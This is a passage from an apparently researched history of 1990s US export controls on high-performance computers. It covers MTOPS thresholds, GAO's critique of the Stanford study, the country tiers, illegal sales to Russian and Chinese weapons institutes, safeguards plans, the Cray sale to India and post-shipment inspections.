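The upper end of the range depends on the work that the government wants to prevent. The researchers collected the minimum computing needs of about 600 American defence applications and looked for important ones that uncontrollable computers could not yet handle. The least demanding of these sets the upper end, because any higher limit would release the computers needed for it. One group of these applications began at about 7,000 MTOPS and another at about 10,000.

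Any threshold between the two bounds was acceptable in principle. A government could control everything that was controllable by setting the threshold near the lower bound. It could instead set the threshold just below the least demanding military application, which let exporters sell more computers without giving up control of any of those applications. It could also weigh sales against security and give up control of a few applications if the market for the computers was large. Goodman and colleagues set out four options for 1995.

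| Threshold (MTOPS) | What the researchers expected |
|---|---|
| 4,200–5,000 | Controls everything that can be controlled, but becomes obsolete in 1996 and 1997 |
| 5,000–7,000 | Gives up very few further applications and remains workable through 1996 |
| 7,000–10,000 | Releases the computers needed for sonar development, radar imaging and infrared detection on ships |
| 10,000–15,000 | Also puts at risk military weather forecasting, drones and the simulation of nuclear blasts by states with test data |

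The applications that set the upper bound in 1995 were mostly sonar and radar. Essentially all the basic nuclear and codebreaking applications already ran on computers below the existing limit of 1,500 MTOPS, and the researchers wrote that these applications "can no longer provide a legitimate basis for an export control regime."

For any fixed list of applications, no valid threshold remains once the lower bound passes the upper one, because the computers needed for everything on the list can no longer be controlled. The researchers' forecasts implied that this would happen quickly. The lower bound would pass the first group of applications in 1997, and the upper bound would then move up to the next group, at 10,000 MTOPS. If the lower bound passed 16,000 MTOPS before 2000, it would pass that group as well. The method would stay usable only if new, more demanding applications appeared, and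 the researchers expected some, mostly in military operations.

Goodman and colleagues therefore recommended a review at least once a year. The lower bound was easy to update from sales literature and market research. Reviewing the applications took more work, and the researchers suggested that people who wanted looser controls should share the burden of proving that an application no longer needed protection. In 1991 the National Academies had already published an appendix arguing that progress in computing had made static thresholds obsolete, although the appendix was not part of the main panel's findings.

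The Clinton administration only partly followed the method. In 1996 it allowed sales of computers up to 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia, which matched the upper bound. For military buyers in the same countries, it required a licence from 2,000 MTOPS, well below the level the researchers considered controllable. When GAO asked how officials had arrived at 2,000, they replied that the agencies had agreed on the figure to be conservative and that there were no minutes of the meetings.

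If the researchers were right, a limit of 2,000 MTOPS could not keep such computers out of China, but it could still stop an American company from delivering one directly to a Chinese weapons laboratory. The two-bound method was designed only for the first of these aims.

### GAO's objections to the study

In September 1998 GAO published a critical review of the decision, which its officials presented the same day at a Senate hearing (U.S. Senate, *GAO Report on High Performance Computers*, 1999). GAO examined the government's evidence and concluded that the Stanford study, the main source, did not support its own central claim. GAO did not propose a different threshold.

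GAO objected that Goodman and colleagues had called computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS uncontrollable without supporting data. The six factors had no firm cut-off points. For instance, companies the researchers consulted said a model became hard to track after anywhere between 200 and several thousand installations. Jeffrey Phillips, one of the GAO officials at the hearing, said the researchers had admitted that these computers did not meet their own definition of uncontrollable. His colleague Harold Johnson said the researchers considered their information sufficient for their theoretical approach, although they had no figures for the number of computers in use at each level.

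William Reinsch, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, replied that the researchers had confidential sales data from manufacturers, which they could not print. He also thought that events since 1995 were a better test of the study than any extra data could have been. He said the market had developed as Goodman had predicted. Thousands of computers rated between 1,000 and 5,000 MTOPS were in circulation by 1998, and a few thousand between 5,000 and 10,000.

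GAO's own export figures allow a rough check. They cover American sales abroad of computers rated at 2,000 MTOPS or more from January 1996 to September 1997.

| Rating (MTOPS) | Computers exported |
|---|---|
| 2,000–2,999 | 2,310 |
| 3,000–4,999 | 1,060 |
| 5,000–6,999 | 268 |
| 7,000–9,999 | 157 |
| 10,000 and above | 172 |

These figures support the study's claim about the range below 5,000 MTOPS, where more than 3,000 computers had gone abroad in less than two years. They give much weaker support to the forecast that computers of 7,500 MTOPS would be uncontrollable by 1997. American companies exported about half of what they made, so the 157 exports between 7,000 and 10,000 MTOPS suggest total sales of roughly 300, spread over several models. Few of those models can have sold even the lowest number at which companies said they lost track of their machines. However, the figures record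 each computer's performance when it left the United States, so they miss any upgrades buyers made later. When GAO asked whether countries of concern had upgraded computers in breach of the rules, government agencies provided no evidence that they had.

GAO also objected that the study declared the cost of control intolerable without calculating it. The omission was serious because the definition of "uncontrollable" depended on cost. Senator Thad Cochran, who chaired the hearing, asked whether computers could then be uncontrollable simply because government and industry were unwilling to pay to control them. Johnson agreed that one could read it that way.

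Reinsch mentioned a figure that could have started such a calculation. Sending an inspector abroad for six weeks to check 20 computers cost $30,000 to $40,000 in travel, or up to $2,000 per computer. Between January 1996 and September 1997, the United States exported 220 computers of at least 2,000 MTOPS to the group of countries that included China, India, Pakistan and Russia. At Reinsch's rate, visiting each of them once would have cost less than half a million dollars before salaries, a small sum for a national security programme. That sum would not have covered visits to the thousands of computers sold to friendly countries, any of which might be resold.

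GAO and Commerce also disagreed about whether to ask first what was dangerous or what could be controlled. Johnson argued that the government should first establish that exports to a particular country were dangerous, because otherwise there was no reason to control them. Reinsch acknowledged that the administration had first asked what it could control and then considered security. Starting with what can be controlled saves effort when a computer clearly can't be, but it is risky when control is only difficult, because how much difficulty a government should accept depends on how much harm the computer could do.

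### Foreign availability

Under the Export Administration Act, goods had foreign availability if controlled countries could get comparable ones outside the United States, without restriction and in large enough quantities to make American controls ineffective. The law did not require the President to apply this test before loosening controls, but GAO applied it to computers and found little foreign supply.

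American companies and their foreign subsidiaries dominated the market. Three Japanese companies competed with them worldwide. Two reported no sales to countries of concern, and the third gave figures only by region. One German company had sold several computers above 2,000 MTOPS to such countries, and a British one had never sold outside the European Union. Japan and Germany had export controls similar to the American ones.

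China, India and Russia could build only small numbers of less powerful computers. American officials believed the Indian machines were rated at about 2,000 MTOPS and the Chinese ones at about 2,500. China had announced a 13,000 MTOPS computer, but the officials could not confirm this, and India had refused to let them test one of its machines. GAO concluded that computers above 2,000 MTOPS were not readily available to these countries from foreign sources without restrictions.

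Reinsch accepted that this was probably correct under the legal definition, but he thought GAO had answered the wrong question. He preferred to ask whether a licence could in practice keep a computer from a determined buyer. The law refers to large quantities because Congress was thinking of trade, but a weapons programme might need only four or five computers, or perhaps ten, and a country could build those at great expense without an industry that competed with IBM. He also pointed out that American computers became a source of supply once they were abroad. His staff had found websites in the Netherlands, Canada, Austria and Israel that offered used machines, many of them above 2,000 MTOPS.

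GAO replied that Commerce itself had not abandoned the older test. In March 1998 the department had told Congress that the key to effective controls was to set them above the level of foreign availability. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency told GAO that only Commerce held this view. The agency thought foreign availability was hard to determine, and that the United States helped create it by exporting computers and parts.

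GAO's findings on resale support Commerce's position. German and British officials told GAO that they did not enforce American restrictions on the resale of computers that had not needed an export licence. Nearly three-quarters of the computers exported between January 1996 and September 1997 went to the group of close partners that included both countries, and none of those sales needed a licence. GAO could not establish whether anyone had resold them improperly. If other supplier countries did not police resales, a country of concern could buy American computers indirectly, even though hardly any foreign manufacturer could supply an equivalent.

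Reinsch's test leaves out whether the United States controls the supply of powerful computers, so foreign availability still matters. If American computers are the only good ones, the United States can decide how many to release, and its own exports largely determine what later becomes uncontrollable. Reinsch countered that restricting exports would create foreign competitors. He expected South Korean, Taiwanese and European companies to enter the top of the market within 9 to 12 months if Washington shut American firms out of part of it. He offered no evidence for that timetable, and the limited range of foreign computers that GAO found makes it look too short.

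### The 1998 follow-up

By then, Goodman and Wolcott had repeated the exercise with a new co-author, Patrick Homer. In *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, they found that hardware controls were "still viable, although much weaker than in the past." A government could still set a valid threshold within a certain range.

Exporters calculated a computer's CTP as shipped, so a buyer could order a small version and enlarge it later. The 1998 study discussed a proposal to address this by reviewing each computer at the highest performance it could reach. Under this proposal, if the 16-processor computer in the earlier example had room for four more processors, it would count as a 7,625 MTOPS machine from the start, and a company would need a licence to sell it in China.

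GAO treated this proposal as support for its own case. If a change in procedure could bring some computers back under control, then Goodman and colleagues had been too quick in 1995 to call them uncontrollable. That argument is fair for computers that were uncontrollable mainly because buyers could upgrade them, but not for machines that companies had already sold by the thousand and that owners could resell as they were. The government nevertheless relied heavily on the 1998 study when it changed the controls again in 1999.

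## Deciding which buyers need a licence

Under the rules of January 1996, whether an exporter needed a licence depended on the computer's rating, its destination and, for 50 countries, the buyer. The Clinton administration wanted to match the controls to the risk in each place, and it made the exporters responsible for judging buyers.

### The four tiers

President Clinton announced the policy in October 1995. The Bureau of Export Administration, the Commerce office that handled export licences, brought it into force through *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996). GAO summarised the policy's four country tiers in its September 1998 review.

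| Tier | Countries | When an exporter needed a licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28, including Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Mexico and Australia | Never, but the company had to keep records |
| 2 | 106, including Latin America, South Korea, South-East Asia, South Africa and Poland | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | 50, including China, India, Pakistan, the former Soviet Union and most of the Middle East | Above 2,000 MTOPS for military or weapons-related buyers and uses, and above 7,000 for everyone else |
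| 4 | Iraq, Iran, Libya, North Korea, Cuba, Sudan and Syria | For practically any computer, and Commerce would normally refuse |

The government could also require a safeguards plan for the most powerful machines in tiers 2 and 3, with conditions such as restricted access and activity logs.

The double limit in tier 3 meant that two buyers in the same city could order identical computers and fall under different rules. If the buyer was a civilian, the exporter could use what Commerce called a licence exception, which McLoughlin and Fergusson explain is a standing permission to export something that would otherwise need a licence. They add that an exporter who uses it certifies that the sale meets the conditions. The government also kept a power, dating from the Bush administration, to block the export of a computer of any rating if it believed that the buyer was working on weapons of mass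 destruction or missiles.

Officials used six criteria to place each country in a tier:

1. evidence of weapons programmes or other activities that threatened US security
2. membership of international non-proliferation and export control agreements, or compliance with them
3. the quality of the country's own export controls, and the risk that goods would leak to someone else
4. its overall relations with the United States
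5. whether the United Nations had imposed sanctions on it
6. its record in earlier licensing decisions

These criteria help officials judge a country's intentions and its reliability as a customer, but not what its scientists could do with a computer of a given speed. As a result, China faced the same limits as Kuwait, Croatia and Angola, although the Energy Department later concluded that China had the most to gain.

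### An order from a Chinese institute

Suppose that in the summer of 1996 a research institute in China ordered the 16-processor computer from the earlier example, rated at 6,125 MTOPS, and told the American manufacturer it would use the machine to model air pollution. The manufacturer could calculate the rating and look up the tier without help. But because China was in tier 3 and the rating lay between 2,000 and 7,000, the need for a licence depended on whether the institute or its work was military.

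The company had to answer that question itself. It could ask the institute for a signed statement, read its publications and send someone to visit. Commerce had published a list of warning signs and urged companies to call if they had doubts. Officials would then look into the buyer and advise the company whether to apply for a licence.

The company could not see American intelligence reports, and it had no reliable way to find out who funded the institute's research or whether it also did contract work for the army. Some industry and government officials told GAO that computer companies lacked the information to tell civilian from military buyers in some tier 3 countries, particularly China. Many Chinese state enterprises had close ties to the armed forces.

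Even a truthful answer from the institute might not have been enough. Scientists run many programs on one computer, and some scientists may use it over a network from another city. Johnston describes a 32-processor Silicon Graphics machine at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which connected its supercomputers behind electronic firewalls. Outsiders could not easily tell which of the academy's computers did military work.

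The company also had little reason to keep asking. Applying for a licence meant waiting while several agencies reviewed the sale, and a Sun Microsystems executive had told Congress in 1994 that his company's products had an average life of 18 months. If the company concluded that the institute was civilian, it could ship the computer immediately. Gary Milhollin, who campaigned against supercomputer sales, told a congressional inquiry that this was a "dishonor system", because an exporter made money by ignoring warning signs.

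The new rules also made offences harder to prove. Previously, only Japan could receive an American supercomputer without an individual licence, so an unlicensed shipment anywhere else was an offence in itself. From 1996 the government had to show that the exporter knew, or had reason to know, that the buyer was involved in military or weapons work. The regulations treated deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but investigators still had to establish what people inside a company had known.

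After shipping the computer, the company had to record the date, the end use, and the names and addresses of the end user and any dealer in between. It reported its unlicensed exports to Commerce every quarter. GAO checked these records and found that one company had named a single intermediary although it used several. Some of that company's foreign customers resold the computers to buyers the company did not know. Another company had submitted statements from its dealers instead of from the actual users, and had listed the end use of several sales as "resale". A third required its dealers by contract to identify the final customer, so a manufacturer could get this information if it insisted.

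### What companies exported

Licence applications fell quickly after the change. In fiscal 1995, which ended in September 1995, Commerce received 459 applications to export high-performance computers, approved 395 and refused one. In fiscal 1997 it received 125, approved 42 and refused six. In both years the rest ended without a decision, and their share rose from about 14 per cent to about 62 per cent.

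The old system refused one licence in a year, so it can't have stopped many sales directly. It may have discouraged some buyers from asking, and it let the agencies examine each customer and attach conditions to the sale. The new rules removed that review from nearly all exports. GAO found that almost 96 per cent of the computers exported in the following two years needed no licence.

| Fiscal year | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Total |
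|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 115 | 7 | 1 | 123 |
| 1995 | 231 | 45 | 25 | 301 |
| 1996 | 594 | 161 | 60 | 815 |
| 1997 | 2,398 | 761 | 171 | 3,330 |

The figures for the first two years cover licensed computers above 1,500 MTOPS, and those for the last two mostly cover computers of 2,000 MTOPS or more. GAO warned that the new rules might not explain all of the increase. Processors were also getting faster, so every year more ordinary business machines passed 2,000 MTOPS.

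Between January 1996 and September 1997, American companies sent 77 of these computers to China and 19 to India, all without individual licences. They also sent 48 to Israel and 28 to Russia. Hong Kong received 82, with a slightly higher combined rating than the 77 that went to the mainland. Hong Kong was in tier 2, so a buyer there could order a computer of up to 10,000 MTOPS without any review, and it stayed in tier 2 after Britain returned it to China in July 1997. GAO thought the United States should watch these exports closely in case Hong Kong's export controls became less independent of Beijing's.

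The Cox Committee later estimated that China might have received 603 high-performance computers. It added up 23 unlicensed exports in 1996, 123 in 1997, 23 computers that the government had licensed since 1994, and 434 that companies said they intended to export in the first nine months of 1998. The last figure is the least reliable because some planned sales fall through. According to GAO's September 1999 report, companies exported only 191 such computers to China in the whole year to mid-November 1998. If that count was complete, no more than about 360 had left for China by the autumn of 1998, which is still several times the number exported there by September 1997.

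### Russia's weapons laboratories

The new rules were less than a year old when American computers reached Russia's two main nuclear weapons laboratories without licences. *IBM Unit Fined $8.5 Million for Computer Exports to Russia* (1998), a bulletin from the US government's information service (USIS), gives the Justice Department's account of the first case.

In early 1995 IBM's Russian subsidiary began negotiating with Jet InfoSystems, a Russian company acting for Arzamas-16, the laboratory in the closed town of Sarov where the Soviet Union had designed its hydrogen bomb. The subsidiary knew what the laboratory did. In February 1996 IBM applied to the US Commerce Department for a licence to sell the laboratory one computer. IBM also needed German permission because it planned to ship the machine from Germany, and in May the German government told IBM it would not approve the sale.

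That same month, the subsidiary began separate talks with Ofort, an affiliate of Jet InfoSystems, about a network of smaller computers linked by a fast switch. It arranged for Arzamas-16 employees to see a similar network at work at a Japanese government facility. In September it sold Ofort 16 computers, two switches and related equipment for about $1.5 million, knowing they were meant for the laboratory. IBM shipped the goods from a European facility to a freight company in the Netherlands, and a truck delivered them in early October. In mid-October, Commerce told IBM it would not grant the licence for the original computer.

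An IBM employee helped install the 16 machines in November 1996. Ofort ordered one more computer that month for about $600,000, and it left the Netherlands for the laboratory in February 1997.

According to court papers cited in *IBM Unit Admits It Made Illegal Sales* (Miller, 1998), the subsidiary also misled IBM headquarters by saying the machines were for oil field research. Prosecutors said the parent company had done nothing wrong. The case is therefore poor evidence that exporters lacked information, since the people making the sale knew who the buyer was. It does show that little prevented a dishonest sales office from making such a sale. Two governments were reviewing a computer for this laboratory, but neither would have seen an order for different machines under another buyer's name unless IBM had applied for a licence.

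The sale became public on 27 October 1997, when the New York Times reported that Russia had bought 16 IBM supercomputers and that a federal grand jury was investigating, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Controversy Over Russia Supercomputer Purchase* (1997). The IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 counts on 31 July 1998, and a federal judge imposed the maximum criminal fine of $8.5 million, about four times its revenue from the sales. Commerce added a $171,000 civil penalty and barred the subsidiary from exporting for two years, but suspended the ban on condition that the company avoided nuclear and military customers.

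Some accounts give 16 computers and others 17, most likely because the lower count leaves out the one that followed in 1997. Arms Control Today's *IBM Fined $8.67 Million for Supercomputer Sale* (1998) gives 17, as the court case did.

Washington wanted the computers back, and Russia refused. Its embassy said officials believed they had acquired the equipment legally. Russia also said American negotiators had promised it access to supercomputers if it signed the test ban treaty, but the Clinton administration denied this. In September 1999 the two governments settled the dispute by moving the machines from the weapons laboratory to a civilian "open computing center". Arms Control Today's *U.S. HPCs to Be Moved to Russian Civilian Center* reports that the transfer involved 16 computers, thought capable of 10,000 MTOPS. But the new centre was also in Sarov, and the laboratory had already had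 most of the machines for nearly three years.

The other sale went to Chelyabinsk-70, in the town of Snezhinsk. In early 1997 Viktor Mikhailov, Russia's minister of atomic energy, announced that his ministry had acquired several American computers, and boasted that they were ten times faster than any Russia had had before. Silicon Graphics supplied them. Johnston reports that its chief executive, Edward McCracken, said Russian officials had told the company the computers were for environmental science. McCracken added that the firm had been naive not to recognise the buyer, the All-Russian Scientific Research Institute for Technical Physics, as a weapons laboratory.

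The company could easily have found out that the institute worked on nuclear weapons. Commerce's 1995 directory of Russian defence businesses listed it as a nuclear weapons design facility, and the institute stated on its website that it worked on nuclear explosives. Press reports put the computers' performance at about 4,500 MTOPS, and GAO calculated that the institute could reach 9,000, or possibly 14,000, by linking them.

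The case took until 2003 to resolve. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the successor to the Bureau of Export Administration, Silicon Graphics pleaded guilty to two felony charges over four computers it exported in 1996. It agreed to pay a $1 million criminal fine. A civil penalty of $182,000 also covered illegal exports to Israel and failures to report sales to China, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates.

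Companies had broken the older, stricter rules too. In August 1992 a Texas firm illegally exported controlled computers to a nuclear equipment factory in China. It pleaded guilty in December 1996, and the court fined it $10,000. The 1996 rules made such sales easier, but these cases do not show how much more common the sales became.

### The Sun computer in Changsha

In December 1996, a Hong Kong dealer for Sun Microsystems sold a computer to an institute under the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The computer changed hands before delivery and went directly to an institute in Changsha, Hunan province, in March 1997. The dealer later told Sun it had understood that the Changsha institute was educational and would use the computer for teaching and research. McLoughlin and Fergusson describe the institute as a weapons research facility run by the Chinese army.

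A senior Commerce enforcement official learned of the sale, asked the American embassy in Beijing about the institute, and gave Sun the answer. Sun then began trying to recover the computer. China's trade ministry at first denied any military connection, but later told the embassy that the real buyer was Yuanwang, a company belonging to the commission in charge of China's defence industry. The ministry also said that the end-use statements given to Sun were fictitious and that no such institute existed in Changsha. The computer returned to the United States on 6 November 1997.

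The dealer said the false paperwork had deceived it, and Sun knew only what the dealer passed on. American officials learned more by asking their embassy, but only after the computer had arrived. The 1996 rules did not require anyone to tell them about the sale, so they had no reason to ask earlier.

### The ten-day rule

In April 1997, William Reinsch told Congress there were 47 American supercomputers in China. By June, press reports put the number in the hundreds. The reports said Chinese buyers had ordered machines rated at about 1,900 MTOPS, just below the limit, and then added processors.

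Floyd Spence, the Republican who chaired the House National Security Committee, and Ronald Dellums, its senior Democrat, proposed an amendment to return responsibility for checking buyers to the government. Computer companies opposed it. Samuel Berger, the national security adviser, called it an "unacceptable limit" on the President's authority and threatened a veto, but the White House later backed down. The amendment became part of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 1998, which Clinton signed on 18 November 1997.

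From 3 February 1998, a company that wanted to sell a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to anyone in tier 3 had to notify Commerce first. Commerce passed the details to the Departments of Defense, State and Energy and to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The company could ship the computer unless any of them objected in writing within ten days, in which case it had to apply for a licence. Companies that already knew their customer was military still had to apply for a licence directly.

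Under this rule, the manufacturer in the imagined sale to the Chinese institute would still have screened the buyer, but it would also have had to give the institute's name to agencies with access to intelligence. Those agencies would have reviewed the sale before the computer left the country and could have stopped it by objecting.

Congress also made the controls harder to loosen. The President had to give 180 days' notice before raising the 2,000 MTOPS level and 120 days' notice before removing a country from tier 3. The Act also required Commerce to visit every computer above that level after its delivery to a tier 3 country.

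### The first 938 notifications

GAO reviewed the 938 notifications that companies made between 3 February 1998 and 19 March 1999. The agencies allowed 828 of the sales and required licence applications for 101. Commerce returned the other nine, mostly because information was missing.

| Destination | Notifications | Allowed | Licence required | Incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 503 | 442 | 59 | 2 |
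| Israel | 95 | 82 | 10 | 3 |
| Russia | 94 | 91 | 3 | 0 |
| India | 39 | 18 | 21 | 0 |
| All others | 207 | 195 | 8 | 4 |

More than half of the proposed sales to India drew objections, mainly because the United States imposed sanctions after India's nuclear tests in May 1998. The share for Russia looks low so soon after two weapons laboratories there had illegally acquired American computers. One reason may be that companies now recognised sensitive Russian buyers and applied for licences directly. Manufacturers submitted 31 direct applications for Russia over roughly the same period, and Commerce approved 12 of them.

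The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency raised 59 objections, the Defense Department 55, the State Department 14 and Commerce three. Some sales drew more than one objection. The Energy Department, which knew the most about nuclear weapons design, raised none, but Commerce said that an agency often did not object if another already had. Twenty-nine of the arms control agency's objections concerned Chinese telecommunications companies. Its officials said these companies had close ties to the army and that the computers could improve its command and control. The State Department objected to two sales to Chinese public security bodies on human rights grounds, although Commerce thought the rule did not allow objections for that reason.

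Of the 101 sales that needed a licence, Commerce approved 16 and refused six. It returned the other 79 applications without a decision, which also blocked those sales. Some companies had missed a 30-day deadline to supply more information about the buyer, and some buyers had cancelled. In a few cases the exporter sold the customer a computer below 2,000 MTOPS instead. Commerce did not track whether companies applied again and relied on its licensing officers' memories, so the exact number of these buyers who went without a computer is unknown.

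GAO also found that the agencies had objected to nine buyers that had previously received an American computer without a licence, four in China, four in India and one in Israel. GAO took this as a sign that the new process was catching suspicious buyers. Commerce replied that the nine amounted to only 2.61 per cent of the earlier unlicensed exports. The objections to the four Indian buyers followed from the sanctions, so only the other five suggest that the agencies knew something about a particular customer that the exporter had missed. The agencies checked only buyers who ordered again, so similar buyers who did not may have gone unnoticed.

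Sales grew quickly. GAO reported in November 1999 that the government had approved the export of 4,092 computers to tier 3 countries between November 1997 and August 1999, including 1,924 to China. Only 141 of the 4,092 had required a licence.

The ten-day review was quick and inexpensive, and it let agencies apply intelligence to decisions that companies had been making alone. Its weakness was that officials assumed a buyer was legitimate if they had no information about it, as a Defense Department study acknowledged in November 1998. The study also warned that a foreign customer could appoint an American company to submit the notification, and that this company might know nothing about the real use.

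## Checking where a computer is and what it runs

Officials reviewed licence applications and ten-day notifications before a computer left the United States. Once it arrived, the buyer could move it, lend it to another institute or run a different program on it. To guard against this, the government could make the buyer accept a safeguards plan, which set conditions on who used the computer and for what, and could send someone to inspect the machine.

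### Safeguards plans

Goodman and colleagues report that the conditions Commerce attached to supercomputer sales included 24-hour surveillance, limits on which staff could use the computer, and special software for auditing its activity records. Surveillance and access limits kept outsiders away from the machine, but only an audit could catch an approved user who ran an unapproved program.

In May 1992 Commerce published a rule that graded the safeguards by country.

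| Buyer's country | Examples | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier states | United States, Japan | None |
| Major allies | Britain, France | Minimal |
| A somewhat larger group | South Korea, Sweden | A safeguards plan |
| Other countries | | A plan, and a certificate from the importing government |
| Restricted countries | Iran | Every safeguard, though Commerce would generally refuse the licence |

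The government certificate let Washington hold someone other than the buyer responsible if the computer was diverted. The safeguards were costly, and workstation makers soon had to meet them too.

By the late 1990s, officials approving a sale could choose from up to 36 conditions, including daily inspection of the usage logs and an audit every three months by an independent consultant.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later published the full text of a standard plan for tier 3 buyers in *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)*. A buyer who signed it promised to:

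- use the computer only for approved activities, and never for work on nuclear explosives, missiles, or chemical or biological weapons
- keep it in a secure building, and not resell, move or upgrade it without permission
- run software that admitted only authorised users, detected attempts to break in and logged all use
- monitor the computer round the clock, inspect programs as necessary and remove any that broke the conditions
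- keep the logs for at least two years and let American officials review them
- admit inspectors at short notice to examine the programs, the logs and the list of users

The plan also banned remote use without permission. BIS defined "computational access" as the ability to create, load or run a program, so a bank clerk who entered transactions into an approved program did not have it. Someone who can load a program can use the computer for anything the hardware allows, including weapons work, which is not possible for someone who can only enter data into a fixed program. If officials permitted remote use, each remote site whose users could load their own programs might need to sign an addendum.

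Under this plan the buyer's side did most of the inspecting. A weather service or an oil company might inspect honestly, but a laboratory that intended to cheat could choose who read the logs. For most commercial buyers, BIS asked only for a signed certificate.

Even so, safeguards screened out some buyers before any inspection, because a buyer who could not accept them did not get the computer. In the Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site*, a US official describes this as the policy for states suspected of building weapons of mass destruction. An interagency group voted against selling Israel a Cray because Americans could not enter the classified site, and a company official said the machine "was going into a black hole". The 1996 rules then ended the requirement for a safeguards plan for computers below 7,000 MTOPS, and the government approved the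 sale, although American staff still could not visit the site.

Officials also disagreed about whether sharing a computer made it safer. The Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers* describes a proposal to sell Israeli universities a Cray and several smaller machines. The Energy Department came to support the Cray and oppose the smaller ones because a scientist working on a bomb would be less likely to be detected on a small computer in his own institute. Cray likewise thought that a weapons designer would not want to expose data on an open network. Another official objected that "safeguards are impossible with such wide access". Additional users might notice weapons work, but inspectors would have more programs to check.

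The United States had trouble applying such rules at home. A record released by the CIA describes a 1980s debate over whether to bar citizens of CoCom's target countries from supercomputers that the US government owned and operated. Every agency supported the ban except the Energy Department and the White House science office, which said nobody had briefed them on the threat. The weapons laboratories did not rate their computers in MTOPS, and in 1999 the Cox Committee concluded that they could not show compliance with export law without an effective system for auditing the programs Chinese users ran.

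### The Cray in New Delhi

The best-documented attempt to safeguard a supercomputer abroad began when India asked to buy one to forecast the summer monsoon. In late 1986 a supercomputer could produce a ten-day forecast in five hours, while less powerful machines took more than 150 hours, or over six of the ten days. India had a convincing civilian need, but it had also exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and bought mostly Soviet weapons. American officials worried that the technology would leak to the Soviet Union or that India would use the computer for defence work.

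The two governments argued about safeguards for a year. American negotiators wanted Americans to operate the computer and to be able to inspect it without warning. India rejected these demands as an infringement of its sovereignty. They reached a tentative agreement in December 1986. Its terms were secret, but the Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* reported a widespread belief that Washington had dropped both demands.

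Washington then limited the machine itself. India had asked for a two-processor Cray X-MP/24, but in October 1987 it settled for the single-processor X-MP/14, priced at $20 million. According to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*, Cray had previously sold that model only to Western allies and the Arabian-American Oil Company. The Indian government told parliament the next month that the two models used identical processors and the same technology (Rajya Sabha, 1987). A weapons calculation that fitted in the smaller machine's memory would therefore have taken at most about twice as long as on the larger one.

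India signed the contract with Cray Research on 5 May 1988, a minister told the Rajya Sabha (1988), the upper house of parliament. The National Centre for Medium Range Weather Forecasting in New Delhi put the computer into service in March 1989, according to its own account (NCMRWF). That was more than three years after the negotiations began.

Martin and Raghuram write in *Fray over Cray* (Down To Earth, an Indian magazine, 1996) that the United States sold the machine "under strict conditions" and kept it under direct American security until 1994. The United States also barred India from using it for space or nuclear research. If these accounts are all correct, Washington gave up operating the computer but kept some control over access to it.

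That control stopped at least one attempt at military use. In May 1992 the Times of India reported that the centre had turned away scientists who wanted to use the Cray for "urgent calculations" for a light combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles. In a March 1993 Washington Post article by Stuart Auerbach, reprinted in *Delayed delivery obsoleted SN1205 before delivery* (2021), Cray officials cited the report as proof that safeguards worked.

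The episode shows that the access limits had some effect, since Indian engineers with an official purpose could not get time on an Indian government computer. But those engineers stated their purpose openly, so the episode is weaker evidence that the limits would have stopped a weather scientist with an approved account from running someone else's program under an innocent name. Only a review of the logs and programs could have detected that, and there is no public record of what any reviewer found.

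The sale was easier to police than most because the centre had one main task, so staff could recognise unrelated work, and because the United States was willing to keep its own security in place for about five years. An institute with many research projects would have neither advantage.

India's second purchase was for such an institute, the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. Cray built the $10 million computer, serial number 1205, but for two years the Bush administration could not agree on how to make sure nobody there would use it for nuclear weapons or missiles. India gave up in December 1992, and the computer stayed on the floor of Cray's Wisconsin factory, where engineers used its parts to test replacements for other machines.

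India had meanwhile spent about the same sum building its own computer, the Param, which linked up to 256 small processors. Gary Milhollin told Auerbach that forcing India to build its own vindicated the policy. But the United States had no say over who used a Param, whereas a sale with even imperfect safeguards would have given Americans access to the building.

American security in New Delhi ended in 1994. Martin and Raghuram do not say why, but the simplest explanation is that the X-MP no longer counted as a supercomputer. The new threshold of 1,500 MTOPS took effect that February, and even a single processor of the much later Cray C90 fell below it. By 1996 the weather centre and the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, the heart of India's nuclear programme, each planned to buy a newer Cray.

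### Visits after delivery

For most exports the government relied instead on post-shipment verification, in which an American official, usually from the embassy, went to the delivery address and confirmed that the computer was there. Some governments would not allow even these visits. Britain, France and Germany carried out the checks themselves and sent Washington the results.

GAO found that embassy staff had checked only 20 computers in three years, and that special teams from Commerce headquarters had made another 19 visits in 1997. American companies exported more than 4,000 high-performance computers in fiscal 1996 and 1997 alone, so officials had checked about one in a hundred.

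Congress tried to close the gap by making visits compulsory in tier 3. By August 1999, 4,092 computers had been approved for export there. At Commerce's rate of 20 computers per six-week trip, checking them all would have taken about 205 trips, or roughly 24 years for one person, and cost $6 million to $8 million in travel. The government could afford that, but it needed many more inspectors and permission from the buyers' governments for them to enter.

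In January 2002 Michael Garcia, the Commerce official in charge of export enforcement, testified that there was a backlog of about 700 inspections. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, he said this included computers that were no longer advanced enough to control. Congress had already tied the inspections to the ten-day notification level in October 1999, so raising that level also reduced the number of inspections.

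The Clinton administration thought it wasteful to visit every site regardless of the buyer's business or how often officials had already been there. Random checks could have deterred cheating with far fewer visits. If inspectors picked one computer in ten, a buyer who had diverted five would face a 41 per cent chance that they picked at least one of those five. However, random checks only work if inspectors can choose any computer, at any time, and see it.

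### China's terms

China had refused American inspections since the early 1980s on grounds of sovereignty, but the United States kept approving exports to it in growing numbers. When American officials recovered the Sun computer from Changsha in 1997, they had no right to inspect it.

In June 1998 the two governments agreed on a system of checks. The Clinton administration kept the text secret because China objected to publication, but the Cox Committee listed what it understood China's conditions to be:

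- China did not consider itself bound by an American request for a visit.
- A Chinese ministry, not American officials, would carry out the check.
- American embassy staff could attend only if China invited them.
- China would decide when a visit took place, and whether it took place at all.
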